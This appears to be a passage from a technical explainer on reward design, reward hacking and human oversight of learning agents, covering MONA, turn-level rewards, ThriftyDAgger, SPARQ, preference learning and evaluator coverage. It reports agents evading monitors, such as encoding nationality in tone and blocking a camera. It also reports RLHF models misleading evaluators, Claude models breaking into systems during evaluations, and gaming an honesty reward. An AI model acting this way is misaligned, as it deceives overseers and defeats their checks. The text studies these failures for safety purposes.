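DeepSeek tried process reward models, which are trained to judge intermediate steps, early in the development of its reasoning model R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons given in the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). General reasoning is hard to divide into small steps, and DeepSeek found it difficult to tell whether a given step was right. Using a process reward model also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the model has to be retrained. For the first stage of R1's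 development, DeepSeek instead used rules that checked the accuracy and format of the model's answers.

Cheng and colleagues reply that summing the scores was the main cause of the hacking. Their results support this explanation for the early collapse, but the "Thank you" runs support DeepSeek's view, because changing the sum only delayed the problem. As a remedy, they brought back some of the checked answers that DeepSeek relied on. *VeriGate* (2026), which uses a verifier to control when step scores count, likewise warns against making a process reward model the main source of reward.

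Another approach is to avoid using a learned judge. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the model builds its solution from program components with declared input and output types, and ordinary code checks each step against those declarations. This requires no step labels, and there is no learned judge for the model to exploit. However, the method only works for tasks that break down into such components, and a step can pass the type check and still be wrong.

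### Approval instead of consequences

Those fixes try to make the step scores harder to exploit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address a different problem, in which each step looks acceptable but an early one makes it easier to earn an undeserved reward later. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA chooses the action with the highest

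immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Like TAMER, it ignores later rewards because the judge has already considered the future. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose steps the overseer expects to be useful.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Valid tests receive a reward of 0.9, whether they are easy or thorough. The program then receives 1 if the tests were easy and 0.6 if they were thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests, which total 1.9, over thorough ones, which total 1.5. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, which is 0.9 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by writing easy tests. It also gains nothing by writing thorough tests unless the overseer's approval takes thoroughness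 into account.

Farquhar and colleagues used this task as the first of three environments, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the full problem. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its programs did worse on separate high-quality tests.

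In the second environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten application alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that almost never triggered the monitor yet scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten application. When finances were identical, it described an English applicant more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant. Under MONA, the model reached about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect the results.

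The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera's view and then pushed both boxes in. With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, it did so less reliably. Letting the agent plan a few steps ahead restored good performance without the agent blocking the camera, but only within a certain range of planning lengths.

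The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the loan decisions of a second, frozen model, the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced that model, and nationality affected the decisions again. This requirement rules out labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which come from completing the solution and checking the answer.

MONA also lowers performance. An agent trained this way will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one that can pursue any route to it. In the loan task, the agent lost the benefit of forbidden information. The loss would be greater where a good strategy surprises the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move.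 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring instead.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The developer has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and the model still has an incentive to make it look better than it is.

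### Agents that use tools

DeepSeek's complaint that steps are hard to define applies less to agents that use tools. *TRACE* (2026) divides an agent's work at each tool call, because the result of a call gives the agent new information. Judging a call is still difficult. For example, a search that finds nothing may be a mistake or a sensible way to rule something out.

Language-model agents are usually rewarded at the end of a task. Suppose an agent has to look up an order, check the refund policy, issue a refund and record it. A program then inspects the final database and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A common training method compares several attempts at the same task and gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, based on whether the attempt did better than average. If a successful attempt included two pointless searches, training makes those searches more likely too.

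*Turn-level rewards* are meant to distinguish useful turns from the rest. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes several ways to judge turns. In TARL, a language model evaluates each turn during training, which improved results over strong reinforcement-learning baselines on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. SWEET-RL, from Meta, uses a critic that has information the agent lacks. AgentPRM trains a critic to predict later success from each state. ITPO derives turn rewards from the final outcomes, without a separate reward model. In tutoring and recommendation tasks, it was competitive with trained critics while using a fraction of the computation.

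Training can sometimes use changes in the environment to evaluate steps. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) introduces BEACON, which detects milestones from observable changes, such as picking up or heating an object in a simulated household, or moving to a page closer to the right product in a simulated shop. BEACON splits each attempt into segments at these milestones and evaluates turns both within their own segment and across the whole attempt. No person or learned model has to judge a turn, but someone still has to decide which changes count as progress. A designer who rewards each such change also needs a record of past milestones, as with the arrow tiles in the boat race.

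Milestones could be especially useful on the web, where agents often get stuck in unproductive loops, according to *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). But websites rarely show progress towards the user's goal, so *MileGPO* (2026) infers milestones from the agent's own attempts. It looks for states that recur in successful runs and traps that recur in failed ones. Used alone, these milestones gave noisy credit, because a state can appear in many successful runs without contributing to them. For example, an agent that habitually opens a help page will also open it in successful runs. The method improved when the researchers weighted each milestone by how reliably it accompanied success and compared what different attempts did from the same state.

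*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against rewarding selected turns. The researchers trained tool-using agents rewarded only by a check of the final state, and varied how they distributed that reward over the turns. Spreading it evenly worked best. Concentrating it on turns that made progress worked as badly as concentrating it on random turns. In the refund example, putting all the credit on the refund itself would not reinforce looking up the order or checking the policy, although the agent needs to do both.

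The paper concludes that spreading the reward evenly across turns should be the default whenever a program checks only the final state. That conflicts with the gains reported for MileGPO, which also starts from final rewards. The results may differ because MileGPO compares alternatives from the same state, whereas moving a fixed reward from one turn to another adds no information about what would have happened otherwise. Testing this would require a direct comparison on the same tasks.

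Extra rewards may also be unnecessary when the algorithm estimates values well. *VETTA* (2026) trains a small critic to predict the value of each turn and of each token within it. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 84.9 percent of the time with a sparse reward and 80.7 percent with a dense one.

Most studies of these agents measure only whether the whole task succeeded, according to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). A success rate can't show whether turn-level rewards produced better steps. An agent that issued the right refund without checking the policy would count as a success, just as the face-mask solution did because of its final answer.

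## How much human attention is needed, and where should it go?

A person can see in a few seconds whether an agent checked the policy before it issued a refund, but training can involve millions of such steps. A rough estimate of the time this takes is

human time = items judged × seconds per item + time spent watching

Judging one million steps at two seconds each takes about 556 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks. Judging only 1 percent takes 5.6 hours, but a person who has to watch every step to find that 1 percent saves much less time. A robot that takes ten steps a second needs about 28 hours for a million steps, so watching and judging would take about 33 hours. Saunders and colleagues likewise spent most of their 4.4 hours on Pong watching frames where no action needed blocking.

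The estimate treats all hours as equally tiring, but an hour of steering a robot may take more effort than an hour of pressing "good" or "bad". *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists cognitive ease among seven qualities of good feedback.

### Who decides when the person looks

Under *human-gated* supervision, a person watches throughout and decides when to step in, as the robot operators did in HIL-SERL. Under *agent-gated* supervision, the agent requests help, which frees the person from most of the watching, but only if the agent can detect when it needs help.

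Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, studied this choice with robots that learn by imitating a person instead of from a reward. They define the burden on the person as

burden = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of interventions, I is the number of actions the person takes in each one, and L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, measured in steps. If switching costs 30 steps, ten interventions of 20 actions cost 500 steps. Five interventions of 40 actions cost only 350, although the person does the same amount of steering.

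A ThriftyDAgger robot asks for help when its situation is novel or risky. The program measures novelty by training several copies of the policy on different samples of the person's demonstrations and comparing the actions they propose. If the actions differ widely, the demonstrations probably offer little guidance for that state. The program measures risk as 1 minus the estimated discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal. It needs this second measure because a familiar state can still be difficult. In one test, the robot had to thread a ring over a cylinder. Every demonstration included this step, but a small error could still wedge the ring against the side.

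The designer sets a budget instead of choosing the thresholds by hand. With a budget of 1 percent, the program sets each threshold so that only the top 1 percent of previously visited states exceed it. The person hands back control once the robot's proposed action is close to theirs and its risk is below the median. This risk limit is stricter than the one for requesting help, which makes interventions longer but less frequent.

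In the ring task, novelty triggered a request on 1.15 percent of steps and risk on 0.79 percent. Hoque and colleagues count each rate as roughly within the budget, but the person has to answer both kinds of request, so the total was nearly 2 percent. The thresholds depend on how states rank against each other, so the request rate tends to stay near the budget whether the robot fails constantly or hardly ever.

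The table compares ThriftyDAgger with three earlier methods and with plain imitation. In SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, the robot signals for help when its action is predicted to differ from the person's. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to help.

| Method | Who decides | Interventions per episode | Human actions per episode | Success without help after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | – | – | 24% |
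| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger needed fewer interventions than HG-DAgger but more than twice as many human actions. By the burden formula, it is less of a burden only if each switch counts for more than about 38 steps. However, the formula doesn't count watching, and a person using HG-DAgger also has to watch about 97 robot steps per episode.

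The extra human actions gave ThriftyDAgger more to learn from, but they don't explain its whole lead. Without the novelty test, the method still collected 35.1 human actions per episode, yet the robot succeeded only 49 percent of the time. Without the risk test, the robot also succeeded 49 percent of the time, with far fewer human actions.

Agent-gated supervision should help most when one person looks after several robots. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With HG-DAgger, the participants skipped the game and watched the robots throughout. Over 350 steps, the robots completed an average of 9.2 insertions with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with either HG-DAgger or LazyDAgger. Participants found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger and 20.9 with LazyDAgger. They still steered a robot for about half of the steps with ThriftyDAgger,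 and at that rate six robots would have taken up all of a person's time.

### Asking when progress stops

ThriftyDAgger requests help based on the robot's current state. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) introduces SPARQ, a reinforcement learning method that bases requests on the agent's progress instead. SPARQ tracks a measure such as the average return or the distance to the goal, and requests help if progress falls by more than a set amount or doesn't improve for a set number of steps.

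Two limits keep the agent from asking too often. The *query budget* is the number of times it may ask, and the *cooldown* is the number of steps it must wait after each query. When the agent asks, it carries out the helper's action instead of its own. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest waiting for one or two typical episode lengths without improvement before asking, and adjusting the cooldown until the average query rate fits the budget.

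They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to grasp a cube on a table. The results after 50,000 steps were:

| When the robot asked | Success | Share of budget used | Return after query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stopped or reversed (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ matched the success of constant asking with half the queries. Asking at random did too, with slightly fewer queries than SPARQ and a slightly higher return. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H explain that the task was deliberately simple, so help was about equally useful whenever it came. The robot observes the cube's two coordinates and chooses two coordinates for its gripper, so it learns much the same thing from any correct example. They argue that SPARQ still helps by spreading its queries evenly,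 which would spare an operator tiring bursts of requests, and they expect it to matter more on harder tasks. The experiment doesn't include harder tasks, and they leave repeated runs with different random seeds to later work.

The experiment also doesn't show how well SPARQ works with a tight query budget. Judging by the figures, the budget was five queries per episode, but even the robot that always asked used only 1.33 on average, presumably because its episodes were very short. A little help was enough for this task, but the results give no reason to prefer SPARQ's trigger to a random one.

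A lack of improvement can also mean that the agent has mastered its task. SPARQ still generated occasional queries after the robot had learned to grasp the cube, and Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest switching queries off once the success rate is high.

In the boat race, the timing of SPARQ's queries would depend on how the designer measured progress. If the measure were the game's score, the score would rise steadily while the boat learned to loop, and SPARQ would send a query only once it levelled off. A rule that switched off queries at a high score could prevent even that query. If the measure were distance to the finish, the same trigger would fire much sooner. ThriftyDAgger would probably request help too, because a person's demonstrations would not include the lagoon and a looping boat is unlikely to finish. A trigger can reveal a wrong goal only if it uses some information besides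 the faulty reward.

### Does SPARQ's reward leave the goal unchanged?

SPARQ also changes what the agent is trained to pursue. At each step, its reward is

r + λf − cq

where r is the task reward, f is the helper's feedback, and λ sets how much the feedback counts. The value of q is 1 if the agent asked and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of asking. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H write that this follows the principles of potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged.

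The formula doesn't have that form, because nothing later cancels the feedback or the penalty for asking. If the agent asks at every step, the last term is a per-step penalty, which creates the same incentive to hurry or give up. If it asks only when progress stops, the penalty applies only to policies that stall.

Positive feedback could have the opposite effect. Suppose λf is 1 and c is 0.05, the value used in the table. An agent then gains 0.95 by stalling until the program asks for help, and it can repeat this after each cooldown until the budget runs out. The reward also depends on the cooldown and the remaining budget, so an agent that can't observe them has the same memory problem as an agent that passes a once-only checkpoint.

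The robot received a separate shaping reward based on its distance from the cube. That reward can be potential-based if the designer sets it up correctly, but the guarantee still would not cover the other two terms. The robot succeeded every time, which suggests that those terms did no harm in this task. A designer who wants the guarantee could leave both terms out of the agent's reward, because the budget and cooldown already limit how often the agent asks.

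### Comparing short clips

The best-known early attempt to reduce the amount of feedback came from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their agents never saw the task reward. Instead, people watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned a reward that would explain those choices, using the rule

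probability of choosing clip 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If clip 1's total is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73. The researchers also assumed that people answered at random 10 percent of the time, so one mistaken answer couldn't distort the reward too much.

| Task | Comparisons by people |
|---|---|
| Each of eight simulated robot tasks | 700 |
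| Each of seven Atari games | 5,500 |
| Making a one-legged robot do backflips | 900 |
| Making a two-legged robot run on one leg | 800 |
| Driving level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 |

People took three to five seconds per comparison. At three seconds each, 700 comparisons take 35 minutes and 5,500 take about 4.6 hours, close to the reported range of 30 minutes to 5 hours. The clips people compared covered less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. The researchers estimated that five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. Cutting the number of labels further would therefore have saved little money.

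With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. The Atari results were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human feedback came from a single run.

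Christiano and colleagues also tried to choose the most useful comparisons by training three reward predictors and showing people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Lightman and colleagues later had more success selecting which maths solutions to label, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the selection rule finds mistakes the judge would otherwise make.

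The timing of the queries mattered too. When the program collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward covered only part of the task. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. In the main experiments, the program spread its queries over the whole run, gradually asking less often, so that people could also judge behaviour that appeared later.

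Clip length affects how long people take to judge each comparison. They need some time to understand a scene however short the clip is, so very short clips waste effort. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Christiano and colleagues therefore used the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length.

### Correcting a few actions

A comparison shows which clip is better but doesn't identify the bad action or suggest a replacement. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ask people to do both. Their method, ICoPro, shows a person a short segment of the agent's behaviour, 25 steps long in Atari games and 10 in a driving simulation. The person can choose one step and give a better action, or pass if everything looks acceptable. Each correction expresses a preference for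 one action over another, and ICoPro combines these preferences with an imperfect programmed reward, without using comparisons between clips.

It trains the agent's value estimates with the penalty

max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, person's action)

where the maximum runs over all actions a, and m(a) is 0 for the person's action and 0.05 for the others. The penalty disappears once the person's action leads every alternative by 0.05. Suppose the boat values turning into the lagoon at 45 and going straight at 10, and a person corrects it to go straight. The penalty is 45.05 − 10 = 35.05, and training reduces it by lowering the first estimate and raising the second. The game's rewards pull the estimates back the other way, so ICoPro keeps applying the penalty throughout training.

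It also labels states that nobody has judged, by treating the action a recent copy of the agent ranks highest as if it were a human correction. These *pseudo-labels* contain no new human judgement. They spread what the agent has already learned to more states and keep the agent from changing too quickly.

In the boxing game, people's place was taken by a simulated labeller, an agent that had trained for much longer. It corrected 500 of 500,000 steps, or 0.1 percent:

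| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Programmed reward alone | 2.0 |
| Corrections alone | 17.9 |
| Both, without pseudo-labels | 40.6 |
| ICoPro | 61.4 |
| The simulated labeller itself | 66.1 |

With 2,000 corrections, ICoPro's average was almost the same, at 61.5, but the results varied much less between runs. In Hero, a harder game, doubling the corrections from 8,000 to 16,000 raised the score from about 17,900 to 23,300. The percentage of steps that need labels therefore depends on the task. The simulated labeller had learned from the same programmed reward as the agent, so these tests mainly show that corrections speed up learning.

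A smaller test, in which people made fewer than 500 corrections per task, gives better evidence that human labellers can change an agent's goal. In Seaquest, the programmed reward counted shooting fish but not rescuing divers. The agent that people corrected rescued 3.2 divers per episode, compared with 1.9 for a simulated labeller that had trained for 46 times as many steps. Jiang and colleagues don't report how long the labelling took.

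When labels are scarce, showing the agent a better action may help more than only marking its step as wrong. Jiang and colleagues also tried a version that subtracted 1 for each corrected step and ignored the suggested action, as RLIF does with interventions. With the same labels, the agent learned nothing. RLIF relies on a person to intervene whenever the agent's behaviour is unsatisfactory, which requires far more watching.

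### Judges that learn from a few labels

Christiano and colleagues train a reward network on a small number of human labels, then use it to score everything else the agent does. Each extra judgement takes very little human effort, but the network can repeat a mistake thousands of times, and it may stop working when the environment changes.

*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem for robots that use cameras. An image classifier detects whether the robot has completed its task. Developers usually train such a classifier once, so new lighting can make it fail. EvoHIL updates it using the operator's confirmations during training. It labels confirmed images as successes and all others as provisional failures. It never uses the classifier's own predictions as success labels, which prevents the classifier from reinforcing its own mistakes.

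The robot receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends, when the operator confirms success or the classifier's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.95 on two consecutive images. Requiring two images reduces false rewards. If a classifier wrongly accepted 1 percent of images and its errors were independent, it would almost certainly make at least one mistake in a 600-image episode, but it would make two in a row in only about 6 percent of such episodes. In practice, neighbouring images look alike, so the protection is weaker.

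EvoHIL tests each updated classifier on separate labelled images before using it. The classifier's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on confirmed images and its accuracy on unconfirmed ones, must be above 92 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent.

Zhang and colleagues changed the scene twice during training on each of two tasks. By the end, the classifiers disagreed with the operator's labels at these rates:

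| Task | Fixed classifier | Updated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a sweet | About 54% | About 4% |
| Putting away a medicine box | About 60% | About 9% |

The updated classifier did worse immediately after a scene change, and on the medicine-box task its disagreement with the labels rose to about 35 percent before it recovered. These figures are not true error rates, because a success that the operator didn't confirm is labeled a failure. The test images could also include ones the classifier had trained on, and each result came from one training run.

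Zhang and colleagues point out that missing confirmations do the least harm if the operator is equally likely to miss a success in every situation. If the operator confirms most successes in bright light but few in dim light, the classifier may learn to treat dim scenes as failures. A person could check the classifier separately by labeling 450 randomly chosen images, which would take 15 minutes at two seconds each and would measure an error rate of 5 percent to within about 2 percentage points. Because successes are rare, the person would also need to label a sample of images that the classifier had accepted.

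The updates appeared to improve the robot's performance. Under changed lighting, EvoHIL without the updates succeeded 70 percent of the time at pushing the sweet and 47 percent at putting away the box. The full system reached 93 and 73 percent, respectively, in the main evaluation.

EvoHIL detects only whether the robot has finished, so it provides no guidance along the way. Zhang and colleagues mention another method, ARHI, that uses occasional human guidance to adapt a more frequent reward produced by a model trained on images and text. Such a model could estimate the robot's stage or progress from video. The designer could then use the estimate as a potential, with Devlin and Kudenko's extension if the model changes during training.

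## What do checkpoints and human evaluators miss?

EvoHIL rewards only the finished task, so a robot that knocks over a glass on the way still receives its full reward. The *coverage* of a set of evaluations is the share of an agent's possible behaviour that at least one of them would detect and assess correctly. Low coverage matters more in training than in an ordinary inspection, because training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including unnoticed faults.

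### Behaviour between checkpoints

In the boat race with once-only gates, a boat that finishes gets a return of 22 whether it races cleanly or rams a rival between the second and third gates, so nothing in the reward discourages ramming. If there is also a penalty of 0.2 per step and ramming saves five steps, the boat that rams gets a return 1 higher than the boat that races cleanly. More gates would constrain the boat's route more closely, but they wouldn't detect a collision, which requires a different kind of check.

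Tests of a computer program leave similar gaps because each test checks only one input. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write programs and gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The benchmark they used averages 34 tests per problem. They chose this reward to imitate human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

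After training, the model produced some wrong programs that passed all three to five tests evaluators wrote for them, even though those tests were never used in training. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test. One program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's. If the evaluators had drawn three tests at random from the benchmark, it would have had about a 2 percent chance of passing all three. But evaluators tended to write simple tests, without large numbers or complicated text, and the training reward had favoured programs that pass simple tests.

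### How many episodes does a person need to review?

Suppose a fault occurs in a share f of episodes. A person reviews n episodes at random and recognises the fault with probability d each time it appears. The chance of missing every case is

(1 − fd)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for a fault that occurs in 0.1 percent of episodes.

| Episodes reviewed | Reviewer recognises every case | Reviewer recognises half |
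|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 22% |
| 6,000 | 0.2% | 5% |

A reviewer who recognises only half the cases needs to watch twice as many episodes for the same assurance. At 30 seconds each, 6,000 episodes take 50 hours. If the reviewer finds nothing in them, the fault is probably rarer than 0.1 percent, but it could still appear in up to 1,000 of a million training episodes.

The calculation also assumes a constant fault rate, but the rate usually changes while an agent is learning. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent found a way around the Blocker only after 16 million frames, so reviewing earlier frames would not have revealed the trick.

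Random review also covers only situations the agent encounters. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. It learned to run right rather than look for the coin. As long as the coin stays there, the two policies look the same, so a person could review every episode and find nothing wrong. A designer who moved the coin would see the difference almost at once.

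### Choosing what to review

Reviewers can find faults much faster by checking the episodes most likely to contain them. Suppose an automatic rule flags 2 percent of episodes, and these include 80 percent of the faulty ones. If 0.1 percent of all episodes are faulty, then 4 percent of the flagged ones are. A reviewer who recognises every fault they see has a 1.7 percent chance of finding none in 100 flagged episodes, compared with 90 percent in 100 episodes chosen at random.

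The other fifth of the faulty episodes never reach the reviewer. If they contain the same fault as the flagged ones, repairing that fault may fix them too. If they contain a different fault, the reviewer won't learn of it. Even if the reviewer checked another 3,000 episodes drawn at random from the unflagged ones, there would be a 54 percent chance of missing it.

A rule that picks episodes for human review works when it uses information connected to the fault. Reviewing the highest-scoring episodes, as in ITERS, would reveal a boat that loops for points, but probably not one that rams its rivals if ramming doesn't change the score. If the agent loses reward only for faults that a person marks, and the person sees only the episodes the rule picks, training favours faults that the rule misses.

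The AI company Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026, when it searched for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security evaluations. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. But the AI agent that carried out the search missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Staff came across them later, while gathering material for an outside investigation, and found a fourth incident.

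Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. A Claude model reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A person spending two seconds on each flagged transcript would have needed about 5,100 hours. The wider search is much stronger evidence than the first, but it also relies on a rule, so the model would not have reviewed an incident that left none of the signs the scan looked for.

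### Faults that an evaluator can't see

In the table above, a reviewer who "recognises half" might have an even chance of spotting each case, or might always recognise one of two equally common kinds of fault and never the other. The chance of finding nothing in 3,000 episodes is 22 percent either way. But if there are two kinds, no amount of reviewing will reveal the one the reviewer never recognises, and if training then removes whatever the reviewer objects to, only that kind will remain.

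Wen and colleagues tested whether *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) can make errors harder for people to see. In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a model trained to predict people's judgements. Besides the programming task, they used questions about long passages, for which the language model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Its reward came from either a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of such arguments, or a general one, trained on people's choices between chatbot replies.

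The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. They could consult the passage or run the program, and they earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
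|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong outputs themselves became more convincing. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After training, they were more consistent, and the evidence the model invented was more plausible. The wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests.

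The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

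Later work has weakened the case that ordinary RLHF has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, from ICLR Blogposts, researchers who had set out to build on the experiment examined its code. They found that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also cut the passages so short that, by one estimate, 86 to 88 percent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When the researchers ran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

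The critics repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They used a newer language model that could read the whole passage, gave the reward model the passage too, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the language model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

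The critics say the first author of the original paper defended the limited information as part of the design, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole text either. They reply that those judges had other help deciding whether an argument was correct, and that the paper doesn't mention the restriction. They also found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they didn't retrain a model on the programming task or on the task-specific reward, or repeat the human study. They accept that rewarding approval can create an incentive to mislead.

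The original experiment is therefore better evidence about poorly informed judges than about RLHF in general. If a judge can't check an answer, training can improve only how the answer looks. The human evaluators had a milder version of this problem. They had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, which take most people more than ten minutes to read. More time or better information might have helped them more than additional answers to judge.

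### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

People who give an agent feedback also have to decide whether to keep the updated agent. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this decision with 280 online participants. The agent moved around a grid. It could gain or lose points by collecting coloured balls, and it lost points for each step and for entering lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched it play on one board and corrected its actions. The program then chose whichever of a few ready-made policies best matched their corrections.

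Some participants automatically received the new policy without a demonstration. Their updates improved the agent's score 74 percent of the time on the board where they had given feedback, but only 65 percent of the time on average over 18 boards. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and chose one. Depending on their group, they saw the policies on the same board as before, on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

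When an update had made the agent worse overall, participants who saw the same board as before made the right choice only 42.0 percent of the time, compared with 72.7 percent for those who saw the board with the largest difference. The same-board group better judged whether the agent had improved on that particular board, and felt the demonstration showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent. Across all answers, the two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so satisfaction was a poor guide to how well they could spot a harmful update.

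The study shows that choosing the right examples can help people a lot, but the rule for selecting them needed the correct scores, so a designer who suspects that the reward is wrong can't use the rule to find the most revealing board. The designer could instead show situations where the old and new policies act differently, although many of those differences may be harmless. The participants also had an easier job than most evaluators, because the researchers told them exactly how many points everything was worth.

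### Fixes that create new faults

Fixing one fault can create another. Penalizing the boat for each time step encouraged crashing, and rewarding language models for correct steps led them to pad their solutions with trivial steps.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The company added a reward to encourage honesty, and the model earned it by piling on disclaimers and caveats. The model also wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one, a habit it picked up from tasks that did. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version of the model. Penalising a model's visible reasoning is another risky fix, because the model may learn to hide the reasoning instead of correcting the fault.

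A designer who adjusts a reward until the current agent behaves well has tested the reward only on that agent's behavior. In the boat race, a step penalty of 0.2 combined with gate rewards made racing the best policy, with a return of 2. On a longer course that takes 120 steps, the same reward would give racing a return of 22 − 24 = −2, so crashing at once would be better. The same problem occurs on any course that takes more than 110 steps.

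The designer can also calculate how much risk the reward makes worthwhile. Suppose a reckless start lets the boat finish in 80 steps instead of 100, but causes an immediate crash with probability x. Its expected return is

(1 − x) × (22 − 16) = 6(1 − x)

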